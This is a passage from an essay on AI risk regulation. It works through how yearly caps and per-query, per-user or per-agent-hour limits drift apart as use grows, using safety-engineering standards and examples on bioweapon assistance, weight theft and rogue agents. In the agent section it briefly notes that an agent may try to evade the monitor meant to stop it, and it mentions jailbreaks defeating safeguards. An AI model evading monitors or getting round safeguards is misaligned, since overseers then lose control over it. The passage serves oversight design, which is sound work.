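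Finally, a yearly total depends on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which are highly uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) collects several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 75% if development goes at full speed, which in its worked example means about 18 months. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%.

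If the risk were constant over each period, the AI Futures figure would convert to about 60% a year and Samotsvety's to about 0.4%. Part of this 160-fold gap arises because the higher figure assumes a sprint to very powerful AI, while the lower one averages over 78 years in which the sprint may come late or never. A regulator could not determine from either figure whether this year's risk was above or below 1%.

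Overlap between risks adds more uncertainty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who as a group put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they all came from the same few events, it could be little more than 10%.

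This objection is correct, but a different unit doesn't remove the uncertainty. A limit per query still depends on an estimate of how often a bad answer leads to a catastrophe. A yearly cap makes that uncertainty visible. The consequences of exceeding it should be proportionate to what people know, and Koessler and colleagues offer some suitable ones. If an estimate is above the limit, the company could have to notify its board or the regulator, or undergo further outside testing, without automatically having to shut anything down.

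### A year, a rolling period or a lifetime

A limit per calendar year resets on an arbitrary date. Under a cap of 1 in 1,000, a company could make a release that adds 0.9 in 1,000 of risk in December and another that adds the same amount in January. It would comply in both years despite adding 1.8 in 1,000 within two months. A rolling limit, which covers any 12 consecutive months, would prevent this. The company would have to update its total every month, which is little trouble if it already keeps a running estimate.

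Neither kind of year limits the risk over a generation. A yearly cap stays the same as use grows, but people receive a new allowance every year:

| Yearly cap | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The yearly figure may be enough for a harm from which society can recover. If society could not survive the harm, the right-hand columns matter more, and a regulator should choose a tolerable total for the century before dividing it into years.

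A year can also be too long. Gan models 18 months of rapid progress in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, making the average monthly danger 15 times as high then as before. An assessment after the first year would give little sign of what was coming, and one at the end of the second would come six months too late. Gan's scenario is deliberately fast, but if progress is anything like it, a cap needs a monthly check as well. A steady risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year.

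In the same model, Gan separates the danger of having a powerful AI system in use, which accumulates with each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in ability. A yearly limit suits the danger of use but suits the danger of training poorly, because a developer can comply by spreading the same gains over more years. For example, if reaching a certain level of ability carries a total risk of 1%, a developer that gets there in one year breaks an annual cap of 0.5%, while one that spreads the gains evenly over two years complies with the same total risk.

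The delay reduces the total only if the developer uses the time to make training safer. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If half the gain came a year later, the total would fall from 1% to about 0.7%, plus whatever risk came from running the existing models for an extra year.

Harm that occurs after the calendar year ends needs its own rule. A model released in 2027 might help people start on weapons that take two years to finish. Suppose the chance of an attack is zero in 2027 and 2028, then 1 in 1,000 in each of the next three years. If the cap counts harm in the year it occurs, the release appears to carry no risk when the company decides on it. By 2029 the company may have withdrawn the model, and nothing it does can reduce the danger. The old release would then use up an entire cap of 1 in 1,000, leaving no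 room for new activity.

Radiation protection has a solution to a similar problem. When a worker inhales radioactive material, American rules count the dose the worker will receive from it over the next 50 years toward the year of the intake. An AI cap could likewise count all the later risk from a release toward the year of the release. The total for 2027 would then be 3 in 1,000, three times the cap, and this would be known while the company could still change its plans.

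A yearly cap that counts a model's future harm in the year of its release requires a longer forecast. Someone would have to estimate, in 2027, how good defences against biological attack will be in 2031. A lifetime limit on each model needs the same forecast and a similar cut-off, such as ten years, but it doesn't add up the harm from different models. The yearly cap counts future harm and adds it up across models, provided that the regulator corrects the totals for earlier years when the estimates change.

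## One risk limit in six units as use grows: a worked example

Limits that are equivalent one year drift apart as use grows, and following one limit through all six units shows how far.

Suppose a regulator caps the risk from one AI developer at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. This number keeps the arithmetic easy. A different cap would change the limits below but not the ratios between them.

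### The base year

In the base year, the developer runs 4 models in 10 deployments, and 800 million users send it 1 trillion queries. An index of all the computation it uses to train and run models stands at 1. Dividing the cap by each amount gives the equivalent limits:

| Unit | Amount in the base year | Equivalent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Deployment | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
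| Query | 1 trillion | 1 in 10^16 |
| User | 800 million | 1.25 in 10^13 per year |
| Compute index | 1 | 1 in 10,000 per index unit |
| Calendar year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The limits per model and per deployment cover one year of service, so a model that stays in service for two years is allowed a total risk of 5 in 100,000.

All six limits allow the same total risk in the base year, although the limit per query looks 250 billion times stricter than the limit per model. By the 3/p rule, the developer would need 30,000 years of base-year traffic without a failure to show by testing alone that it met the limit per query.

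Two of the amounts are based on ChatGPT use. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research on ChatGPT's traffic, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 0.9 trillion a year, which the example rounds up to 1 trillion. Weekly users are a stand-in for user-years, because more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any one week. The numbers of models and deployments are assumptions.

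### A year of growth

Now suppose that, in a later year, the developer has 8 models, 30 deployments, 10 trillion queries and 1.2 billion users, and its compute index is 20. The regulator leaves every limit where it was. The table gives the total risk that each one now allows, and how far each rate would have to fall to keep the total at 1 in 10,000:

| Unit | Growth | Yearly risk the limit now allows | Rate that would keep to the cap | Required fall in the rate |
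|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 times | 2 in 10,000 | 1.25 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Deployment | 3 times | 3 in 10,000 | 3.3 in 1,000,000 | 67% |
| Query | 10 times | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^17 | 90% |
| User | 1.5 times | 1.5 in 10,000 | 8.3 in 10^14 per year | 33% |
| Compute index | 20 times | 20 in 10,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Calendar year | none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

A developer exactly at the cap would cause one catastrophe every 10,000 years on average. A developer exactly at the compute limit would now cause one every 500 years and still comply.

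The last column shows how far each limit has to fall, not how much safety work the developer has to do. If the danger grows with the number of queries, the developer has to make each query ten times safer, whichever unit the regulator uses. Cutting the limit per user by a third would have the same effect as cutting the limit per query by 90%, since both bring the total risk back to 1 in 10,000.

After three years of growth at the same pace, the limit per user would allow a risk of 3.4 in 10,000 a year, and the limit per query would allow 1 in 10. The compute limit would allow 0.8 expected catastrophes a year, which is a 55% chance of at least one if catastrophes are independent.

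Traffic also grows during the year. Suppose queries rise smoothly from a rate of 1 trillion a year at the start of January to 10 trillion a year at the end of December, for a total of about 3.9 trillion. A developer that stayed exactly at 1 in 10^16 per query would use up its cap by early July. To stay within the cap, it would have to forecast its traffic and make each query safer before the growth arrived.

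### How much growth the published figures support

The growth factor for users is the best supported. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, 1.5 times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI gave a similar count at a December briefing, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

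ChatGPT has grown more than 1.5-fold in a year before, and Anthropic's Claude has grown faster still. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose 3.2-fold, from 250 million in October 2024 to 800 million a year later. Google's Gemini app grew about as fast as ChatGPT in the latest year, from roughly 650 million users to more than 1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). But the market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that Claude grew by about 640% in a year, to 56 million monthly users (Finance.ua, *ChatGPT встановив рекорд*). A limit per user would have let Anthropic's permitted risk grow more than sevenfold that year.

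The tenfold growth in queries is harder to justify. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports a rise from 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 to more than 2.5 billion in mid-2025. Weekly users went from 300 million to about 700 million over the same period, so prompts per user rose by only about 7%. Limits per query and per user would have loosened by almost the same factor.

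OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If every user sent 50% more messages and the number of users also rose by 50%, total messages would grow 2.25-fold, far less than tenfold.

Automated use is growing faster than the number of users. Between October 2025 and the following spring, traffic from software built on OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens a minute to more than 15 billion, by OpenAI's count, while weekly ChatGPT users rose by only about an eighth. From 2023 to October 2025, this traffic grew 30-fold and weekly users eightfold, according to keynote figures in Willison (2025), *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. Google processed about 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by its 2026 developer conference, nearly seven times the 480 trillion of May 2025, according to Network World's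 *Google transforms its data center architecture for agent era*. However, longer documents or longer reasoning would raise token counts even if the number of queries stayed the same.

Agents are the most plausible route to ten trillion queries. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google's AI computing infrastructure, told Network World that agents could increase the number of transactions up to 100 times. Suppose 9% of the base year's trillion requests became agent tasks that each called the model 100 times, and the rest stayed as they were:

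0.91 trillion + 0.09 trillion × 100 ≈ 9.9 trillion

Users would have asked for no more than before, and counting each task as one query would leave the total at 1 trillion. The tenfold growth therefore depends partly on how queries are counted. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, make counting even harder because they watch a user's email and calendar and act without being prompted.

The factor of 20 for compute is an assumption, and it is high for a single year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). For compute to have grown 20-fold in that time, each dollar would have had to buy about five times as much compute. Two years of that spending growth would give a factor of about 15,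 so 20 is more believable over two years or a little longer.

If compute grew only 3.8-fold in a year while queries grew tenfold, the query would replace compute as the loosest unit. Either way, both limits would allow much more risk than the cap.

Of the six units, models and deployments are the easiest to multiply on paper. Google plans to ship new models monthly, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026). That would be twelve a year, three times the base year's four, though many of them might share one allowance under the family definition proposed earlier. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

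One model can also appear in many products. At its September 2026 conference, OpenAI introduced dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, and a faster service tier for the same model (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). By December it had extended dots to a cheaper subscription and to Europe. These launches and extensions could count as four deployments or as one.

An error in the forecast would matter as much as the choice of unit. If a developer planned for 2.25 trillion queries, made each one just safe enough to stay within the cap, and then received 10 trillion, it would exceed the cap by a factor of 4.4 even though its safeguards worked as planned.

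### A hazard that does not follow use

So far the example has assumed that risk grows with use. Suppose instead that the developer's entire risk in the base year is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone steals one model's weights and uses them to cause a catastrophe. Queries then increase tenfold, and the developer does not improve its security.

The chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 10,000 a year. Divided by 10 trillion queries, it is 1 in 10^17 per query, a tenfold improvement on the base year. The company could truthfully publish that figure. It could also let its security decline until theft was ten times as likely and still meet the per-query limit.

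Theft is an extreme case, and other hazards follow different units. The next table supposes that the developer makes nothing safer and that all its risk follows the quantity named at the top of each column. Each entry is the reported figure after growth as a multiple of the base-year figure:

| Reported figure | Theft of one model's weights | Misuse that follows users | Faults that follow queries | Harm that follows compute |
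|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per model | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| Risk per deployment | 0.33 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Risk per query | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk per user | 0.67 | 1 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Risk per compute unit | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total risk per year | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 20 |

Any figure below 1 looks like progress, and any figure above 1 would put the developer over its limit. The bottom row gives the change in public risk. If misuse grows in proportion to users, for example, the public faces 1.5 times as much risk while the figure per query falls by 85%. No hazard in this table exceeds the compute limit, because compute grows fastest. The two hazards that grow most exceed the per-user limit, although users are the wrong unit for both.

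The row for models averages the risk over all of the developer's models, and on that average the theft case passes. But one model carries the entire risk of 1 in 10,000, four times the limit of 2.5 in 100,000. A regulator who applied the limit to each model separately would find a breach in both years, even though the developer never exceeded the cap. That finding would be useful because it would identify the model that needs better security.

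Real developers face a mixture of hazards. Suppose theft accounts for half of the base-year risk and queries for the other half. After traffic grows, theft still contributes 0.5 in 10,000, but queries contribute 5 in 10,000. The total risk has risen 5.5 times, but someone who looked only at the risk per query would see a 45% improvement, from 1 in 10^16 to 5.5 in 10^17.

### When use falls

Rate limits tighten the total when use shrinks. Suppose the developer loses half of its queries, users and compute but keeps the same 4 models and 10 deployments:

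| Unit | Amount | Yearly risk the limit allows | Rate the cap would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Deployment | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Query | 500 billion | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10^16 |
| User | 400 million | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10^13 per year |
| Compute index | 0.5 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 per index unit |
| Calendar year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

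The limit per query is now twice as strict as the cap. Under the cap alone, the developer could let each query become twice as dangerous, perhaps by cutting its safety staff as revenue fell. Bystanders and the remaining users would then face the same total risk as before from a service that did half as much good, and bystanders would probably benefit less.

In the theft case, if traffic halves, the total risk stays the same but the risk per query doubles to 2 in 10^16, so the developer breaks the per-query limit. The developer could meet the limit again by improving security, or by serving 500 billion more harmless queries, which would not reduce the risk of theft.

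There is little sign yet that total use of any developer's models is falling. Sensor Tower found that people spent about 5% less time in ChatGPT in the month after they installed Claude, but ChatGPT's monthly users still grew by about 62% over the year. Use is more likely to fall for a single old model, whose weights stay on the servers while customers move to its successor.

Suppose an old model still answers 10 billion queries a year and has a 2.5 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe through theft. The limit of 1 in 10^16 per query allows a yearly risk of only 1 in a million, so the model's risk is 25 times too high. Deleting the model may be the easiest way to comply, and that would be a good result. But it would be an accidental effect of the limit, and the developer could avoid deleting the model by pooling its queries with those of a popular new one.

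### Shared flaws, other developers and stronger models

The example adds up the risks of separate models, which overstates the total if they share a flaw. The developer could then argue for a per-model limit up to four times looser, but that would not account for how severe it would be if four models failed at once. The example understates the total if interacting agents make the risk per query rise with traffic, and a 90% cut would then not be enough to offset tenfold growth.

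The example also has only one developer. If three developers each have the same cap, the permitted total is 3 in 10,000 a year, however the traffic divides between them. A limit per query has the advantage that the permitted total doesn't change when customers move from one developer to another or when a new developer takes some of the existing traffic.

A limit per user doesn't share that advantage, because people use more than one product. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have about a billion users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Adding ChatGPT's 1.2 billion gives 3.2 billion users, and at 1.25 in 10^13 each, the limit would allow a risk of 4 in 10,000 a year. But someone who uses all three counts three times. TVN24 also warns that the figures aren't comparable, since OpenAI counts weekly users and its competitors count monthly ones.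 Google alone could claim nearly 2 billion users by adding the Gemini app's users to the billion who use AI Mode, its conversational search, though many people must use both.

The example also doesn't allow for models becoming more capable. If the next generation made each query twice as dangerous, a developer with ten times the traffic would have to cut the risk per query by 95% instead of 90%. A developer using 20 times the compute, with twice the risk per unit of compute, would have to cut that risk by 97.5%.

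A rate limit does respond to this kind of change, provided that someone estimates the rate again. A developer whose risk per query doubled would then break the limit even if its traffic stayed the same. But the rate is hard to estimate. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Sol in five of eight safety categories, Shivam reports, but it was also better at producing working exploits for security flaws. Those results don't determine whether a query to the newer model is more or less dangerous.

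Capability and use also tend to rise together. OpenAI markets GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as good as its flagship at a lower price, and a cheap, strong model attracts traffic. Each query may therefore become more dangerous in the same year that the number of queries multiplies, and a per-query limit would have to tighten for both reasons to keep the total risk at 1 in 10,000.

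## Choosing the unit and writing the limit

Two widely used safety standards address the choice of unit. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, gives a rule for choosing it. The US military's standard leaves the choice to the analyst, and its history shows what happens when the analyst doesn't state which unit they chose.

### The rule in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers systems such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Each protective job that a system does is a safety function, and engineers give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The unit depends on how often the function has to act. If that is at most once a year, engineers state the probability that it fails when called on. If it is more often, or if the function works all the time, they state its rate of dangerous failures per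 hour. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), by a testing company, gives both scales:

| Integrity level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
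| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

A home smoke alarm is a low-demand function. Its sensor is always on, but years may pass before there is a fire. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why low demand matters in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A broken alarm harms nobody until there is a fire, so the useful number is the chance that it is already broken when the fire starts. When a function has to act constantly, any failure can lead directly to an accident, so the useful number is how often it fails.

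The two columns are linked by a formula from the IEC's own explanation, which the automation company Omron reproduces in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

This holds only if the protection fails independently of the equipment it protects. The electronics company Analog Devices notes that the two scales agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly once a year. Above that frequency they diverge. A function that fails on 1% of demands causes one accident a century if it faces one demand a year, and one accident a year if it faces a hundred a year.

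*How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) works through an example from the process industry, where a related standard, IEC 61511, allows either unit for frequent demands but gives no guidance on choosing between them. In the example, a valve with a mechanical backup must open when gas pressure builds up. The tolerated accident rate is 1 in 10,000 per year.

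| Demands per year | Allowed chance of failure per demand | Integrity level | Routine tests needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 in 1,000 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 in 10,000 | 3 | 36 |

In every row the valve is allowed to fail on demand 0.01 times a year, or about 1.1 times per million hours. On the hourly scale that is only level 1, however many demands there are. The same valve with the same tolerated accident rate therefore needs level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the unit and the number of demands. The hourly limit is also easier to keep, because it doesn't require forecasting demands.

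AI safeguards fit both columns. A filter that screens every request to a model works constantly, which suggests a limit on failures over time. But a hardware component that breaks stays broken, while a filter may misjudge just one unusual request. A rate per request describes these scattered mistakes fairly well. A jailbreak that spreads among attackers is more like a broken component, because anyone who knows it can get past the filter until the developer fixes it.

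### Items and fleets in the US military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has two descriptions for each probability level. One applies to a single item, such as a vehicle, and the other to the whole fleet. An appendix, which is guidance only, adds example numbers:

| Level | One item | Fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
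| Probable | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time in its life | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible in its life | Unlikely, but people can reasonably expect it | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | People can assume it won't happen in its life | Unlikely but possible | Less than 1 in a million |

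The words and the numbers don't match if the numbers are per item lifetime, because something with a 5% chance of happening over an item's life will not happen to it "several times". The two could match if the 5% were per year and the item lasted 40 years. The appendix lists possible denominators, including the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service, without recommending one. It also advises analysts to define the size of the fleet. The mandatory part of the standard describes "Improbable" as generally less than one in a million, with no unit.

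Earlier versions had the same problem. According to slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the numbers in the previous version applied to an individual item, not the fleet, and the version before that didn't specify which. The slides trace the one-in-a-million figure to munitions work, where it had seemed out of reach.

The level an analyst reports can depend entirely on this choice. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, takes about 20,000 armoured vehicles in war zones, which had 751 rollovers in just under five years. Twenty-one of those killed someone. He rates the hazard "Occasional", using the fleet description. With the appendix's numbers, the same 21 accidents give:

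- about 1 in 950 per vehicle over the whole period, which is Occasional
- about 1 in 4,600 per vehicle-year, which is Remote
- about four a year for the fleet, which is Frequent

These rates are approximate because the number of vehicles changed over the period. Counting all rollovers, not just fatal ones, would raise each rate 36-fold.

The standard requires every programme to document the numerical definitions of probability it uses. If accident reports later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, the responsible official must formally accept the revised risk.

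### The procedure

The two standards, and the experience of aviation and nuclear power, suggest the following order of work for a limit on AI.

1. Name the harm. State its severity, which hazard causes it, and how to decide whether an AI system caused it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a useful test for any threshold: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model.
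2. Identify what the probability grows with. A simple way is to imagine doubling one quantity while everything else stays the same. If traffic doubled tomorrow, would this hazard double? If the model stayed in service for another year, would it?
3. Pick a unit that follows that quantity and that an outsider can count. Where no unit does both perfectly, a rough proxy with good records is usually better than an exact one that only the developer can measure. A unit that doesn't follow the hazard at all is useless however good the records are.
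4. Define the unit's boundary. Specify when one unit begins and ends, and what happens when someone splits or merges units. Two people with the same logs should get the same count.
5. Forecast exposure, with a high estimate as well as a central one.
6. Convert to a yearly total by multiplying the rate by the high forecast. Harm that may come later counts toward the year of the decision that makes it possible.
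7. Set a rate limit and a total cap together.
8. Fix in advance what triggers a recalculation.

The seventh step needs both limits because a cap alone lets each unit of activity become more dangerous when use is low, and a rate limit alone lets total risk, including the risk to people who don't use AI, grow when use is high. The yearly cap C becomes stricter than the rate limit r once yearly exposure passes C/r.

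A regulator should set r so that C/r lies some way above current use. Call the ratio between them the headroom. It determines how long the developer has before growth brings it up against the cap:

time until the cap binds = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Headroom | Use grows 1.5 times a year | Use grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 2.7 years | 5.7 months |
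| 10 | 5.7 years | 1 year |

A headroom of 3 makes the rate limit three times stricter than the cap requires at today's level of use. But developers need headroom because use can grow while they improve their safeguards. If the improvements take six months and use grows tenfold a year, a developer needs a headroom of at least 3.2.

The regulator could require recalculation when use reaches, say, half of C/r. Other triggers should cover changes in the hazard itself, such as a new ability, a new tool, or an incident of a kind that the estimate had treated as very unlikely. A change in the ratio between two units also justifies recalculation. If tokens per query double in a quarter, a query no longer represents the same amount of use as it did when the regulator set the limit.

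### Help with a biological weapon

To apply the procedure, suppose again that a regulator caps one developer's risk at 1 in 10,000 per year, and that a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 1,000 people. The regulator allots 4 in 100,000 to biological weapons, 3 in 100,000 to theft of model weights and 3 in 100,000 to agents acting outside their instructions. This split and the inputs below are arbitrary. If a thief uses stolen weights to make a biological weapon, the event counts only as theft, so it isn't counted twice.

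As with other deliberate misuse, the probability depends on how many capable people try and how often they succeed, not on traffic. It probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users either, at least once a model is open to the public. Anyone serious about building a weapon will sign up early, while the next hundred million users will mostly want help with ordinary tasks such as writing emails. The share of attackers therefore falls as the user base grows, and a fixed limit per user would allow more total risk without good reason. The number of users matters more when a developer opens access in new countries or removes an identity check, because that can admit attackers who had no access before.

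The unit that follows this hazard is the serious attempt, meaning one sustained effort by a person or group to get a model's help with a weapon. It corresponds to a demand in IEC 61508, and the same formula applies:

catastrophes per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to a catastrophe

Suppose there are 10 serious attempts a year, and that help from the model leads to a catastrophe in 1 of every 5,000 cases. To stay within a limit of 4 in 100,000 a year, no more than 1 attempt in 50 may get past the safeguards. An outside team could check this by acting as the attacker. By the 3/p rule, the team would need about 150 independent attempts without a success, which is expensive but possible for a large developer.

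Lundteigen and colleagues use a formula from reliability engineering that shows how often safeguards must be tested to reach the figure of 1 in 50. If hidden failures appear at a rate λ and the tests that reveal them are τ apart, a single component has an average chance of about λτ/2 of being broken when it is needed. Suppose that a new jailbreak defeats the safeguards twice a year, and that every test finds it and leads to an immediate fix. With monthly tests, the safeguards are down about 1 time in 12. Reaching 1 in 50 would take weekly tests. If the number of attempts rose from 10 to 40 a year, tests would be needed about every two days.

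Even that is optimistic, because an attacker who persists for a month can wait for the next jailbreak. Lundteigen and colleagues find a similar limit for their valve. If the tolerated accident rate were ten times lower, the valve would need testing almost every day at 20 demands a year, which they consider unrealistic. For AI, beyond some point, making jailbreaks rarer or restricting access would make more sense than testing more often.

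Nobody outside the developer can count serious attempts, and the developer probably can't either, so the attempt is a suitable unit for measuring safeguards but not for the main limit. The main limit should be a yearly cap for each model family, covering every month in which anyone outside the company can use it, with a share for each access tier. The same method can be used to check when publishing the weights would break the cap. Once people can remove the safeguards, nearly every attempt gets past them, and the risk becomes 10 × 1/5,000, or 2 in 1,000 per year, which is 50 times the allotted share. A developer could publish the weights only if the model were much less capable or there were far fewer attempts.

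### Theft of model weights

The chance that a model's weights are stolen grows with time and with the number of places that store them. Attackers probe large companies constantly, and nobody can count the attempts, so IEC 61508's reasoning also supports a rate over time. A suitable unit is the site-year, meaning one year in which one data centre or office stores the weights of a model above a stated level of ability.

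An outsider can count sites from an inventory. A site should count from the day the weights first arrive, which may be long before release, until someone deletes the last copy there. Cloud companies and customers that host the weights also count as sites. A site that holds five models counts once, since one intruder could take all five.

With 6 sites, an allotment of 3 in 100,000 allows 5 in a million per site-year. If 1 theft in 100 leads to a catastrophe, the chance of theft must stay below 5 in 10,000 per site-year. Penetration testers can look for weaknesses that make theft likely, but they can't measure a probability that small. Adding up the risks at each site also misses weaknesses the sites share. A single stolen administrator password might open all six, much as one earthquake can damage every reactor at a station. The developer should therefore assess its central systems separately,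 as if they were a seventh site.

The number of sites is the developer's own decision, so this limit needs little headroom. It could read:

> The developer shall keep the probability that someone steals the weights of its covered models and uses them to cause an event with more than 1,000 deaths at or below 3 in 100,000 for thefts in any 12 consecutive months. It shall also keep this probability at or below 5 in 1,000,000 per site-year. It shall recalculate both figures before it adds a site, before it places a more capable model at an existing site, and within 30 days of any unauthorised access to a site.

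### An agent acting outside its instructions

An agent can go wrong at any point while it is working, so the hazard grows with the hours that agents spend acting. Its controls are part of normal operation, which IEC 61508 classifies as continuous mode. This supports using the agent-hour as the unit, counting hours spent in testing and in training with tools. Companies can log agent-hours, and an auditor can check the logs against computing records.

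If the forecast is 100 million agent-hours a year, the allotment of 3 in 100,000 comes to 3 in 10 trillion per agent-hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 10 trillion agent-hours without a catastrophe, so nobody can test it directly. A limit on serious incidents is easier to test. A serious incident might be any case in which an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system. If 1 in a million of these would become a catastrophe, the limit allows 3 incidents per 10 million agent-hours, or 30 a year. That seems high for a limit on catastrophe, which is a reason to doubt the assumed 1 in a million. If 1 in 100,000 would become a catastrophe, the limit would allow only three a year.

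California's attorney general has alleged 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI. Without knowing how many agent-hours the allegation covers, nobody can tell whether the rate is high or low.

Developers also use monitors to watch agents and stop unauthorised actions. The demand formula can include these monitors. If agents try something unauthorised 1,000 times a year and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, there are 10 incidents a year. But the independence condition is harder to meet here than in a chemical plant, because an agent, unlike a pressure valve, may try to get round the system meant to stop it. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

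If the danger comes mainly from permissions granted at the start of a task, the limit should apply per task instead, as with take-off hazards on aircraft. The developer should also set separate rates for agents with different permissions, and base each rate on tests of the longest tasks and largest connected groups of agents it plans to run.

The choices for the three hazards are:

| Hazard | Grows with | Unit for the rate | Rate limit | Yearly allotment |
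|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Capable people who try | Serious attempt | 1 in 50 get past the safeguards | 4 in 100,000, per model family if there is only one |
| Theft of weights | Time and number of copies | Site-year | 5 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Agent outside its instructions | Hours of autonomous work | Agent-hour | 3 in 10 trillion | 3 in 100,000 |

The rates are in different units, as they should be. Only the last column can be added up. If the developer has several model families, the 4 in 100,000 applies to all of them combined.

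### How a limit goes wrong

Most failures leave traces that an outsider with the right records could spot:

- A split release. The number of models or deployments rises, but the number of pre-training runs and the total traffic don't. The regulator should compare the number of allowances a company claims with the number of model families it has trained.
- A redefined query. The reported rate drops suddenly while tokens and revenue hardly change, for example because the company has started to count every model call in an agent task. Reporting both counts for a year after any change would expose this.
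- An outdated forecast. Every safeguard performs as planned, but exposure passes the forecast before the year is over. The valve that Lundteigen and colleagues describe would have ten times the tolerated accident rate if its designers planned for 2 demands a year and it faced 20. Monthly figures for actual exposure divided by forecast exposure would show the problem early.
- A rate without its exposure. A reader can't work out the yearly total from what the company has published. In one of Smith's examples, an analyst multiplies a simulated failure rate by the result of 577 failure-free trials, gets 1.3 in a million, and assigns the level "Remote". But the example doesn't state how often the situation would arise. If it arose 1,000 times in an item's life, the chance would be 1.3 in 1,000, which is "Occasional".
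- Units mixed across hazards. A company publishes one figure for everything, such as total risk per query, and it improves whenever traffic grows. Each hazard should have its own rate, and the company should convert them all to yearly totals before it adds them.

The exposure time alone can move a hazard from one level to another. Smith gives the example of a part that fails once in 100,000 hours on average. Its chance of failure is about 2% over 2,000 hours, which is "Probable". The chance would be 0.2% over 200 hours, which is "Occasional", and 18% over 20,000 hours, which is "Frequent".

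### Are the estimates too uncertain for the unit to matter?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still think it doesn't matter. The chance that a chatbot's answer leads to a catastrophe might be a hundred times higher or lower than anyone's best guess. If so, a factor of two or ten from the choice of unit is small compared with that error, and converting the limit carefully only makes a guess look more reliable than it is.

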